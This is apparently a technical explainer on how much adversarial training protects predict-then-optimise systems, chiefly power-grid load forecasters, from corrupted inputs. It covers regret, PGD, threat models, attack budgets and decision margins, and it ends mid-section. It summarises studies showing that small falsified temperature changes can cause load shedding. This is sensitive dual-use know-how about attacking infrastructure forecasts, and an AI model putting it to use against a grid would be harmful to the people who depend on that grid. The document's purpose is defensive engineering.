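# How much adversarial training is enough to keep an optimiser from acting on corrupted predictions

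## From an altered input to a wrong decision

Many organisations make routine decisions in two steps, an arrangement operations researchers call predict-then-optimise. First, a statistical model, the predictor, estimates an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the travel time on a road. Then a second program, the optimiser, searches for the decision that would be best if the estimate were right. Because the optimiser takes the prediction as given, anyone who can alter the predictor's input can change the decision without touching the optimiser. A corrupted prediction is one that is wrong because someone altered the input.

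By 2004 researchers had noted that spammers could get past filters by adding innocent words to their messages, and from 2014 onwards others showed that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. Inputs deliberately altered to mislead a model are called adversarial examples. One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on such inputs so that it makes fewer errors on them later. This uses computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the developer has to decide how much of it to do. There is no accepted rule for how much is enough when the model feeds an optimiser. Much of the experimental evidence comes from image classifiers, where the wrong label is itself the harm, whereas in predict-then-optimise the harm comes when the optimiser uses a wrong prediction to make a decision.

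### From the weather to the generators

Electricity grids supply the case that researchers have worked out in most detail. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, built a scheduling pipeline on more than eight years of real grid data. Their predictor is a neural network with two hidden layers. It takes in the past day's demand and temperature, the next day's temperature forecast, and indicators for weekends, holidays and the time of year, and it puts out the expected demand for each of the next 24 hours. The optimiser turns this into a generation schedule, with a limit on how far output may change from one hour to the next. For actual demand $y$ and scheduled generation $z$, each hour costs

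$$50\,[y-z]_+ + 0.5\,[z-y]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}(z-y)^2,$$

where $[v]_+$ means $v$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Falling one unit short therefore costs 50.5, and overshooting by one unit costs 1.

Because shortages are so expensive, the optimiser should schedule somewhat more than the expected demand. It can do this because it uses a spread around the forecast, which Donti and colleagues estimated from the network's past errors. The extra margin covers ordinary forecast errors, but an attacker has no reason to keep the errors that small.

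Grid operators usually split scheduling into two problems. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) sets out both in full. Unit commitment, done the day before, uses the load forecast to choose which generators to switch on, given their start-up costs and minimum running times. Economic dispatch, done on the day itself, sets the output of those generators to meet actual demand as cheaply as possible. If they cannot meet it, the operator cuts off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. A bad forecast distorts the choice of generators, and dispatch can only partly correct for this. An attacker can corrupt the forecast through its weather data, which forecasters commonly take from outside services, as *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) points out. In Chen and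 colleagues' simulations, temperature changes of at most 4°F raised the forecast error from under 2 per cent to between 9 and 13 per cent.

### Regret

Write $x$ for the inputs, $f_\theta(x)$ for the predictor with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $y$ for the true value, and $c(z,y)$ for what decision $z$ costs when the truth is $y$. Given a prediction $\hat y = f_\theta(x)$, the optimiser returns

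$$z^*(\hat y) = \arg\min_{z}\; c(z,\hat y).$$

The usual measure of harm is regret, which Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field, define as

$$R(\hat y, y) = c\big(z^*(\hat y),\,y\big) - c\big(z^*(y),\,y\big).$$

The first term is the cost of the chosen decision under the actual outcome, and the second is the cost of the best decision under that outcome. Regret is never negative, and a perfect prediction brings it to zero. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, the regret becomes $R(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$. Prediction errors usually cause some regret even without an attack, so the damage due to the attack is the increase over $R(f_\theta(x),y)$.

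Regret has to be defined carefully for the grid. Mandi and colleagues restrict their survey to problems in which the unknown quantity affects only the cost, because an unknown in the constraints can lead to a decision that turns out to be impossible. Demand is an unknown in the constraints, because supply has to match it. Donti and colleagues deal with this by putting a price on shortage. Xu, Wang and Teng (2024), in *E2E-AT*, add a second optimisation, called redispatch, which corrects the schedule once actual demand is known and charges heavily for load shedding. Both approaches give every schedule a finite cost, so regret is well defined.

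### Equal errors, unequal harm

A small prediction error can do more damage than a large one. Mandi and colleagues illustrate this with an optimiser that can take only one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3, so the right choice is the second. The first three rows below use predictions from their example, and the last applies the same rule to a smaller error.

| Predicted values | Squared error (summed) | Item chosen | Regret |
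|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 1 | second | 0 |
| 2.5 and 2 | 1 | first | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 4 | second | 0 |
| 2.8 and 2.7 | 0.18 | first | 0.5 |

The third prediction has more than twenty times the squared error of the fourth but does no harm, because the choice depends only on which predicted value is larger.

Generators behave in much the same way. Chen and colleagues use a toy grid with two equal generators. Suppose each can supply 100 megawatts, ignoring reserves and ramp limits. If demand will be 60 megawatts and an attacker pushes the forecast up to 95, the operator still switches on one generator and dispatch follows the real demand, so the 35-megawatt error does no harm. If demand will be 101 and the forecast is 99, the second generator stays off and some customers lose power. The decision margin is how far a prediction can move before the decision changes, and it differs from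 one day to the next.

Problems with smoothly curved costs have no such cliffs, yet part of the error is harmless there too. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, considered problems in which the predictor estimates costs. They proved that, as long as the same constraints stay binding, the gradient of regret with respect to the prediction is

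$$\nabla_{\hat y} R = P_H(\hat y - y).$$

The matrix $P_H$ rescales the prediction error by the curvature of the objective and keeps only the directions in which the decision can still move. For example, suppose an operator divides a fixed total output among several generators according to their predicted costs. Overestimating every cost by the same amount doesn't change the division, but overestimating one generator's cost shifts output away from it. The theorem holds only locally. A large enough error changes which constraints bind, and the formula at the original point then no longer applies.

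### Two ways to train the predictor

Two-stage training ignores all this. The developer fits the predictor for accuracy alone, typically by minimising the average squared error, and connects the optimiser afterwards. Decision-focused learning puts the decision inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \|f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\|^2 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

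Training for accuracy and training for the decision would give the same result if perfect prediction were possible. Real predictors make errors, and decision-focused learning shifts those errors to where they do less harm to the decision. In the grid experiment of Donti and colleagues, the network trained for accuracy had the smallest forecast error, but the network trained on the scheduling cost reduced that cost by 38.6 per cent. The gain varies with the task. In a battery-trading experiment in the same paper, the decision-trained network did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

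Training on decisions is also harder. Gradient methods use the derivative of the decision with respect to the prediction, which for many optimisers gives no useful information. A linear programme, for example, has an optimal solution at one of finitely many corners of its feasible region. Its decision therefore stays constant over ranges of predictions and then jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Mandi and colleagues describe the usual remedies, which smooth the optimisation problem or replace regret with a substitute that has useful gradients. Training also requires solving the optimisation problem for every example on every pass through the data.

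Accuracy is still worth having, since Lee and colleagues note that with linear costs, minimising squared error can be consistent with reducing expected regret. But a developer cannot assume that each gain in accuracy brings a better decision, which is why Xu, Chu and Teng (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations*, recommend choosing among forecasters by the operating cost they lead to as well as by their accuracy.

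Neither way of training defends against an attacker, since both formulas average over data as they were collected. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (November 2026) instead minimises the conditional value at risk of regret, which is the mean regret over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. This still doesn't cover an attack, because those cases come from the collected data and an attacker can create new ones.

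### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work builds on:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation represents the attacker and searches for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible without moving any single input by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The outer minimisation represents the defender and fits the parameters to the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues worked with image classifiers, but the formula works with any loss. If $L$ is squared error, the predictor is trained against inputs that make the forecast less accurate. *E2E-AT* instead uses the cost of the resulting schedule as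 $L$, so the predictor is trained against inputs that lead to worse decisions.

For a neural network the inner problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \eta\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x^t),y\big)\Big).$$

The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each input increases the loss. PGD moves every input by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that increases it, then applies the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$, which returns any input outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the weather service reports 90°F for a summer afternoon, the budget is 4°F and the step size is 1.5°F. A cooler reading would lower the demand forecast and increase its error, so the gradient is negative and the first step gives 88.5°F. If the sign stays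 the same, the second step gives 87°F. The third would give 85.5°F, but the permitted range is 86 to 94°F, so the projection returns 86°F. In practice, all the hourly temperatures move at once, each in its own direction, and the search often starts from a random point within the budget.

In the outer step, the developer computes the loss between the actual demand and the network's forecast from the altered temperatures, then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. This trains the network to forecast actual demand from slightly false temperatures, so one would expect it to rely less on temperature.

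PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input. Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, although the experiment could not rule out exceptions. Adversarial training also does not remove the weakness it targets. Their best network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.8 per cent after a 20-step attack.

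### What "amount" can mean

A developer who wants more adversarial training can change five settings. Epsilon defines the attacks that the training should cover, and the other four control how thoroughly it covers them.

- The size of epsilon. It has the units of the input, so it can be a number of degrees. Xu and colleagues, in *E2E-AT*, scaled their weather inputs to run from 0 to 1 and trained with budgets of 0.02 and 0.03, or 2 and 3 per cent of the range.

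- The share of altered examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) alters $k$ of the $m$ examples in each batch, and *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only the examples it ranks as most influential, to save computation. The share can matter a good deal. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), an image classifier trained on altered images plus an equal number of clean ones reached 78.0 per cent accuracy on clean images and 20.9 per cent under a 2,000-step PGD attack. Without the clean images the figures were 62.3 and 39.2 per cent. Under a ten-step attack the order was reversed: the classifier trained on the mixture scored 56.2 per cent and the other 52.5.

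- Their weight in the loss. This is separate from the share. A batch with one altered example in four, each counted three times, gives altered and clean data equal influence, and so does an evenly split batch with equal weights, but the evenly split batch contains twice as many attacks to learn from. Reported weights are easy to misread. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* the weight $\lambda$ multiplies the loss on altered examples, while in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* a weight with the same symbol multiplies the loss on clean ones.

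- The strength of the attack used in training. For a fixed epsilon, a search with more steps generally finds more damaging inputs. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with a large epsilon on a one-step attack had no resistance to PGD, because they had overfitted to the narrow set of inputs that one step produces. Strong attacks alone can leave gaps as well. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), which measures strength by the number of PGD steps, reports that networks moved on to stronger attacks forgot the weaker ones, and its remedy is to mix all the strengths in every batch.

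- The length of training. Developers commonly run adversarial training for longer than ordinary training, a practice that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) follows with 150,000 steps for a toy model. Computing time is a poor guide to this setting, because the attack uses up much of it. With seven PGD steps, each update of the predictor takes eight passes through the network, and in a decision-focused pipeline every one of those passes includes solving the scheduling problem. To save time, Xu and colleagues reused gradients between the attack and the parameter updates, which brought the number of passes back to that of ordinary training.

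## Which attacks to assume

The developer can't choose the right values for these settings until they have specified which attacks the system must withstand. Security researchers call this written specification a threat model. It describes what an attacker can change and by how much, what they know about the system, and what they are trying to achieve. Training that is ample when temperatures can be off by 1°F may be far too little at 5°F, and no amount of training helps against an attacker who can rewrite the generator schedule directly.

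### What the attacker can alter

False data can enter a predict-then-optimise system through the predictor's inputs, its training data, the true values, or the optimiser's parameters. Standard adversarial training covers only the predictor's inputs.

Some inputs are more exposed than others. Chen and colleagues let their attacker change only the temperatures, not past loads or the calendar. A developer can do the same for any system by setting a budget of zero for each input an outsider cannot reach. Training against a falsified calendar would make a forecaster rely less on the day of the week, with no gain in security.

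An attacker who can reach the training data can plant examples that spoil the predictor before anyone uses it. Mandi and colleagues cite research in which such poisoning worked against decision-focused models, even when the attacker had designed it for two-stage ones. Adversarial training doesn't address poisoning, because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the collected data.

An attacker can also change the true values. Mandi and colleagues describe a training scheme in which an imaginary adversary alters them to raise regret, while the developer looks for the parameters that keep regret lowest. On a grid, this would correspond to someone shifting actual demand after the operator has fixed the schedule. The shift never passes through the predictor's inputs, so resistance to false temperatures is weak evidence of resistance to this attack. Falsifying the optimiser's parameters, such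 as generator capacities and line limits, also bypasses those inputs. A perfect forecast can then still lead to a bad schedule, and the remedy is to secure the optimiser's data.

By 2023, work on load forecasting had shown that attacks on inputs also succeed against predictors that output a number, and that they make the resulting decisions worse. Mandi and colleagues nevertheless doubted that year that such attacks carry over easily to decision-focused learning, because the attacks apply, in their view, to classifiers with a finite set of outputs.

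### Two studies of attacks on load forecasts

Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on hourly Swiss electricity demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and on day-ahead weather forecasts for several cities. Demand usually lay between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. The simulated grid had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts, and the operator kept 3 per cent of forecast demand in reserve. The attacker knew the type of network but not its parameters. In one version of the experiment, the attacker could train a substitute on historical data, and in the other, the attacker could query the real forecaster a limited number of times.

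Temperature changes of at most 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, and changes of up to 5°F moved it by more than 1,200. The reserve on a forecast of 8,000 megawatts is only 240, so even the smaller temperature changes could shift the forecast by more than the reserve.

The direction of the error made a large difference. When the attacker inflated the forecast, the operator started unneeded generators. Small temperature changes added little beyond start-up costs, but on some days larger ones added four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. When the attacker deflated the forecast, the operator had too few generators running. Over ten weeks with a 4°F limit, the grid shed load on 27 per cent of days under the substitute-model attack and on 31 per cent under the query attack. On more than 85 per cent of days, the running generators could not raise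 output as fast as demand rose.

The second study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, added a transmission network, with a separate forecast for each local load. On a standard 14-node test grid with capacity more than 1.5 times the yearly peak, clean forecasts never led to load shedding. An attacker who knew the network's layout and could alter the temperature data by 5°F caused shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Corrupting the forecast for a single load was enough on over 40 days. Attackers who did not know the layout and chose loads at random also caused shedding, but had to corrupt more forecasts to do as much damage. For a 118-node grid, the study gives only a one-day example, in which five or ten corrupted forecasts led to overloaded lines and load shedding.

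This is good evidence that a few degrees can matter, but weaker evidence of how often a real grid would fail. Both grids are simplified, and no human operator questions an odd forecast. The attacker can also change every hour's temperature by the maximum allowed at once. Chen and colleagues argue that the altered temperatures would escape notice because they look similar to the originals. That is a looser standard than running them through a detector.

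### How far each input can move

Chen and colleagues list three ways to cap an attack: by the number of altered values, by the average change, or by the largest change. A cap of 4°F on the largest change lets an attacker shift all 24 hourly temperatures by 4°F. A cap of 4°F on the average change also lets the attacker shift a single hour by 96°F if the other hours are left unaltered.

Most work on adversarial training scales the inputs to a common range and lets each one change by at most the same amount, epsilon. This is convenient for images, where every input is a pixel. In a forecaster, the same epsilon allows a different physical change for each input. If temperatures in the data run from 0 to 100°F, an epsilon of 0.03 is 3°F. If solar output runs from 0 to 40,000 megawatts, it is 1,200 megawatts at every hour, including midnight, when actual output is zero.

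In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied factories that shift production to the hours when a neural network predicts cheap electricity. They attacked the network's inputs using the same epsilon for every input, measured roughly in standard deviations. The search sometimes produced solar power at night and negative wind generation. Kortmann and Cramer removed these changes because anyone would spot them, and in some cases this removed a large part of the attack. A predictor trained on the unfiltered inputs would have learned partly from attacks that nobody could carry out.

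It is therefore better to give each input its own limit in physical units and to exclude impossible values. In place of a single epsilon, the permitted changes are then

$$\mathcal U(x)=\{\delta:\ |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{for every input } i,\ \text{and } x+\delta \text{ is physically possible}\},$$

and the projection step in PGD has to return the search to this smaller set.

Such limits don't describe some attacks well. A compromised feed might multiply every reading by the same factor, or add an error that grows steadily. The attacker then chooses only one or two numbers, instead of the 24 that hourly limits allow, but the errors may exceed those limits. If an attacker withholds the data, the forecaster falls back on older values, and the error depends on the weather; it could be 20°F on the day a cold front arrives. An epsilon large enough to include that day would also admit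 every other pattern of 20°F errors, so it makes more sense to list withheld data as a separate attack.

### Setting the budget from tolerances and checks

The attack budget for an input should be at least as large as the input's ordinary error. If a sensor is accurate to within 1°F, or a weather forecast is typically wrong by 3°F, the predictor's training data already contains errors of that size, although not ones chosen to do harm. The upper limit is the change that somebody would notice.

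Weather services already check their data automatically, so the limits they use are a natural place to look for a ceiling on the attacks to assume. *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations* (Zahumenský, 2004) proposed a set of these checks to the World Meteorological Organization. An air temperature fails if it differs by more than 3°C from the value a minute earlier, lies outside −80 to +60°C, has varied by less than 0.1°C over an hour, or is below the dew point.

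Such limits are good at finding broken sensors, but a deliberate attacker can change readings a lot without exceeding them. A rise of half a degree a minute passes the first test and adds 6°C in 12 minutes. Comparison with neighbouring stations would catch much of this, but Zahumenský's proposal covers only checks on a single station.

A recent case in Paris suggests that the gap is real. *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the second time from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. That averages just over 0.4°C a minute, so a steady rise would have passed the 3°C test. The French weather service filed a police complaint alleging tampering. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse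 and Baudier Kim) reports that users of the betting platform Polymarket had won bets on both spikes. Traders, independent meteorologists and the head of a firm that certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport were among those who raised the alarm. The second jump, 5°C or 9°F, is nearly twice the largest change in the 2019 studies, though it affected one station briefly.

An operator can get a firmer ceiling by comparing the supplied temperature $x$ with a reference $r$ from an independent source and raising an alarm when they differ by more than $\tau$. An altered value $x+\delta$ escapes the alarm as long as

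$$-\tau-(x-r)\ \le\ \delta\ \le\ \tau-(x-r).$$

Suppose the alarm limit is 4°F and the honest value is 3°F below the reference. The attacker can then raise it by 7°F without setting off the alarm. If the honest value is at the lower limit, the attacker's budget reaches $2\tau$, twice the alarm limit, so a developer who sets epsilon to the alarm limit makes it too small. This bound comes from arithmetic, not an established rule for choosing epsilon, and it holds only if the attacker cannot also alter the reference. A tighter alarm reduces the adversarial training needed but causes more false alarms.

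If the budget is too small, attacks larger than the budget but below the alarm limit can reach a predictor that was not trained on them. If it is too large, the predictor learns to discount readings that are nearly always right. A load forecaster that discounts temperature will be slow to respond to a real heatwave, even when there is no attack.

Kortmann and Cramer's results show how much can depend on this choice. From plots of the altered inputs, they judged that a human user could overlook changes of up to about 0.1 standard deviations. The table gives the extra electricity cost in November 2024 for two simulated plants under their more damaging attack. Shifting production to cheap hours had saved the aluminium plant €305,000 that month, and the hydrogen plant €896,000.

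| Budget (standard deviations, approx.) | Aluminium plant | Hydrogen plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | €3,500 | €10,100 |
| 0.1 | €16,800 | €40,900 |
| 0.5 | €401,500 | €785,500 |

Within the 0.1 limit, the attack reduces each plant's savings by less than a tenth, so a developer might reasonably skip adversarial training. But that conclusion relies on a judgement by eye of what users notice, which is weak evidence. The damage more than quadruples from 0.05 to 0.1, so a modest mistake in that judgement could change the conclusion.

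### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full knowledge has the predictor's parameters and can compute exactly how each input affects the output. An attacker without them has to estimate this, either by querying the predictor or by training a substitute model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, keeping the parameters secret offered little protection. Querying the forecaster produced about as much forecast error as full knowledge did. Using a substitute did somewhat less damage, with an error of 9.8 per cent against 11.7 for the query attack on the same recurrent network. The substitute learned from the same data as the real forecaster, and Chen and colleagues note that other data could make the attack weaker.

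Later work still assumes that attackers can send queries. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines attacks on the load forecasts used to restore power after an outage, and points out that forecasting models increasingly run on cloud platforms that outsiders can query. An attacker may not need to see the forecasts, since *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs a hidden predictor from the optimiser's decisions alone, for problems with linear objectives.

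Keeping the predictor secret is a poor reason to do less training. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the predictor, and standard adversarial training already does this because PGD uses the predictor's own gradients. The assumption may overstate the danger, since Kortmann and Cramer observe that attackers without the parameters are generally less effective. The overstatement is probably greatest for systems that accept no outside queries and publish no decisions.

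The threat model should also cover what attackers know about the optimiser. On the 14-node grid, attackers who knew the network's layout could cause load shedding by corrupting fewer forecasts. If that layout is public, or several contractors have it, the threat model should assume that attackers know it.

### Forecast error or costly decisions

Kortmann and Cramer compared two attacks with the same budget. The first was designed to maximise the error in the price forecast. The second pushed the forecast towards the reverse of the day's pattern, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack caused two to three times as much forecast error, yet with budgets up to 0.1 it barely changed what the plants paid. Even with a budget of 0.5, all the plants kept more than 60 per cent of their savings under the first attack, while under the second the aluminium plant lost more than it had saved.

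The first attack did little harm because it tended to move all 24 prices up or down together, which leaves the cheapest hours the same. A developer who assumed that attackers want to increase forecast error would have concluded that the factory was safe and trained mainly against harmless inputs. The second attack was only a rule of thumb, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that better-designed ones could cost more.

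On the power grid, the aims of causing costly decisions and causing forecast error are more alike, because the level of demand determines how many generators run. But an attacker seeking costly decisions would mostly push the demand forecast down, while one seeking forecast error would push it in whichever direction moved it further.

Some attackers want neither. If the Paris readings were falsified to win bets, any harm to a forecaster using them would have been a side effect. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, take up an older argument that a fraudster wants money from stolen accounts, which is not the exact opposite of what an email filter wants. They give the attacker a separate objective:

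$$\min_\theta\ \max_{X\in S(\theta)} F(\theta,X),\qquad S(\theta)=\arg\min_X f(\theta,X).$$

Here $F$ is the defender's loss, $f$ is the attacker's loss, and $X$ is the data the attacker produces. In this model, the attacker chooses the $X$ that minimises $f$. If several choices of $X$ do so, the attacker picks the one that makes $F$ largest.

For the same set of permitted changes, an attacker of this kind can never do more harm than the attacker in the ordinary min-max problem, who picks the change that is worst for the defender. Modelling the attacker's real aim can therefore avoid some unnecessary training, but only if the developer has identified that aim correctly. If the aim is unknown, the min-max version with decision cost as the loss is safer.

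### Keeping the attacker realistic

The 2024 model put no limit on the data an attacker could produce. In a follow-up, *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of getting a spam email about a compromised account past a filter. A light rewording kept the meaning, and its numerical representation had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, out of a maximum of 1. A string of meaningless letters scored only 0.735 but was more effective against the filter. An unrestricted attacker in the model would therefore choose the meaningless letters, which are of no use to a real spammer.

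Their remedy is to require each altered item $X_i$ to stay close to its original $X_i^0$:

$$d(X_i,X_i^0)\ \ge\ s,$$

where $d$ measures similarity and $s$ is a threshold. A lower $s$ gives the attacker more freedom. Benfield and colleagues trained filters on the earliest 2,000 items in a collection of emails and another of product reviews, then tested them on later years, as spammers and fake reviewers changed their methods. Across 100 random starting points, the loosest of three thresholds, 0.9, consistently gave the lowest median performance. The restricted model also gave much steadier results than the unrestricted one. Its advantage in peak performance was smaller.

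Letting the attacker alter more items had mixed effects. With ten altered items, the filter did best in some test years and worse in others. Benfield and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs enough influence during training for the filter to anticipate real changes, but that too much makes the filter overly pessimistic.

These were text classifiers with no optimiser behind them, so their thresholds do not apply to a grid. But the underlying problem, training against data that no attacker would send, is the one Kortmann and Cramer met with solar power at night. For weather data, a realistic restriction might require readings from neighbouring stations and successive hours to change together. Benfield and colleagues suggest estimating the threshold from pairs of original and tampered items, or trying several values where no such pairs exist. The second method requires test data that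 contain real attacks or good imitations of them, which few grid operators are likely to have.

### A threat-model checklist

The checklist below is filled in for a load forecaster that buys its weather data. The entries are illustrative, and no standard prescribes them.

| Item to write down | Example entry | How a wrong entry distorts the training |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs within reach | Hourly temperatures from the weather service | Leaving one out leaves it undefended; adding an unreachable one makes the forecaster neglect good data |
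| Largest change | Whatever keeps each temperature within 4°F of a second, independent service | Too small leaves a gap below the alarm limit; too large weakens the response to real weather |
| Permitted patterns | Changes that neighbouring stations share, and loss of the feed | Free movement in every hour overstates the threat; ignoring a lost feed understates it |
| Knowledge | Forecaster's parameters and grid layout | Assuming secrecy leads to too little training if outsiders can send queries or see decisions |
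| Aim | Highest operating cost, including load shedding | Assuming forecast error can direct the training at harmless inputs |
| Left to other defences | Training data, actual demand, generator and line limits | Counting these as covered gives false confidence, however much training the developer does |

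## How much prediction error the decision can bear

A threat model specifies how much an attacker can change the inputs. The developer also needs to know how much the prediction can change before it does harm, so that training can aim to keep the error below a limit in megawatts or euros. That limit depends on what counts as a wrong decision.

### Three standards

The strictest standard requires that an attack never change the decision, so the operator switches on the same generators with and without it. This suits choices from a short list, and testers can check it without knowing the true demand because they only compare two decisions. However, harmless changes also count as failures, such as swapping two generators that cost almost the same.

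Under a regret limit, the operator accepts a changed decision if it costs no more than a chosen amount above the best decision, say €400 an hour. The developer has to say whether the limit applies to every hour or to an average, because a yearly average of €400 an hour permits a loss of €3.5 million in a single hour if regret is zero in all the others.

The remaining standard is that no decision breaks a constraint, so that no customer loses power and no line overloads. An inflated forecast can meet this standard and still exceed a regret limit, because it only leads the optimiser to start unneeded generators. When the forecast is too low, the largest shortfall the decision can bear is the spare capacity, such as the 3 per cent reserve in Chen and colleagues' simulations, or less when generators cannot raise their output fast enough.

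Planners often set targets that allow some failures. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks* (Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues) gives the example of a hospital that orders enough extra beds for 95 per cent of nights. The hospital can run short on about 18 nights a year. If ordinary forecast errors already cause 11 of those shortages, an attacker can cause seven more without making the hospital miss its target.

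### Margins for thresholds and rankings

The unchanged-decision standard requires finding the decision margin, which is how far a prediction can move before the decision changes. Suppose the operator of a small grid starts a second generator whenever the forecast is 100 megawatts or more. A forecast of 106 megawatts has a margin of 6 megawatts, and only a downward error can change the decision. If a third generator starts at 200 megawatts, a forecast of 130 has a margin of 30 megawatts downwards and 70 upwards. Both margins are worth recording because a missing generator and an unneeded one have very different consequences.

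A decision that depends on a ranking also has a margin. A factory that runs in the eight cheapest hours of the day, for example, depends on the order of 24 predicted prices. Suppose the eighth cheapest hour has a predicted price of €50 and the ninth €56. An attacker can raise the first price and lower the second, so the margin is half the gap, or €3 per price. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*: the top $k$ items stay the same under every error of up to $e$ per score exactly when the gap at the cut-off is at least $2e$. They also note that adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking, which fits Kortmann and Cramer's results for factories.

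The same error can disrupt one task much more than another. Zhou and colleagues took neural networks that could both classify images and search for similar ones, and rounded their weights to four bits. For one network, this changed the predicted class for 6.2 per cent of images but the top search result for 45.5 per cent of queries. The rounding disturbed the scores by similar amounts in both tasks. The results differed because training had pushed the right class's score well above the others, whereas nothing had separated the best search result from the second best. Rounding does not target narrow gaps as an attacker would, but the comparison shows why an error limit from one system may be wrong for another.

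### Margins for linear programmes

The decision of a linear programme jumps between corners of the feasible region, and it also has a margin. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, showed that classification is a special case, with one corner for each class. The margin of a linear programme therefore extends the margin of a classifier, which is how clearly one label scores above the others.

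Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, give a formula for it. When the limit applies to the largest error in any single cost, the formula becomes

$$m(\hat c)=\min_{v\neq z^*}\frac{\hat c^{\top}(v-z^*)}{\|v-z^*\|_1}.$$

Here $\hat c$ is the vector of predicted costs, $z^*$ the chosen corner and $v$ any other corner. The numerator is how much more $v$ is predicted to cost than $z^*$. The denominator adds up how much each part of the decision would change between the two corners, which is also how fast errors in the predicted costs can close the gap. Liu and colleagues prove that an error smaller than the margin leaves the decision unchanged.

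For example, an operator needs 100 megawatts and can buy from three suppliers.

| Supplier | Predicted cost per MWh | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A | €40 | 100 MW |
| B | €46 | 100 MW |
| C | €44 | 20 MW |

The best plan is to buy everything from A. Moving 20 megawatts to C looks €80 an hour more expensive and changes two quantities by 20 megawatts each, so the margin against that plan is 80/40, or €2. Moving everything to B looks €600 an hour more expensive and changes two quantities by 100 megawatts each, so the margin is 600/200, or €3. The decision's margin is the smaller of the two, €2.

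The margin does not measure how much harm an error does. If the predictions in the table were right, an attacker who can shift each one by slightly more than €2 can cost the operator €80 an hour, and one who can shift each by slightly more than €3 can cost it €600. But if A's true cost were €10, the prediction would be wrong by €30 and the decision would still be right.

Large problems have too many corners to list. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, compute the margin from reduced costs, which solvers for linear programmes commonly produce. An option's reduced cost is how much the total cost would rise per unit of that option if the current plan, which leaves it unused, began to use it. Dividing the reduced cost by the size of the change that one unit would make to the plan gives the distance to one boundary.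 The smallest of these distances is the margin.

A wide margin shows that a decision is stable, but not that it is right. If the predictor's errors lead to the wrong decision even without an attack, a wide margin means that small changes in the predictions will not change that decision.

Margins are also useful after a possible attack, because Liu and colleagues' result holds whether the developer measures the margin at the honest prediction or at the altered one. If the prediction on the operator's screen has a margin of 10 megawatts and no attack within the budget can shift the prediction by more than 8 megawatts, the honest prediction would have led to the same decision.

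### Decisions that move smoothly

Some decisions have no margin at all, because any change in the prediction moves them slightly. Suppose two identical generators share a fixed total output, and running one at output $z$ costs $cz+\tfrac12 hz^2$ an hour. The optimiser balances their marginal costs. If the predictor overestimates one generator's $c$ by $e$, the optimiser moves $e/(2h)$ megawatts to the other one, and the regret is

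$$R=\frac{e^2}{4h}.$$

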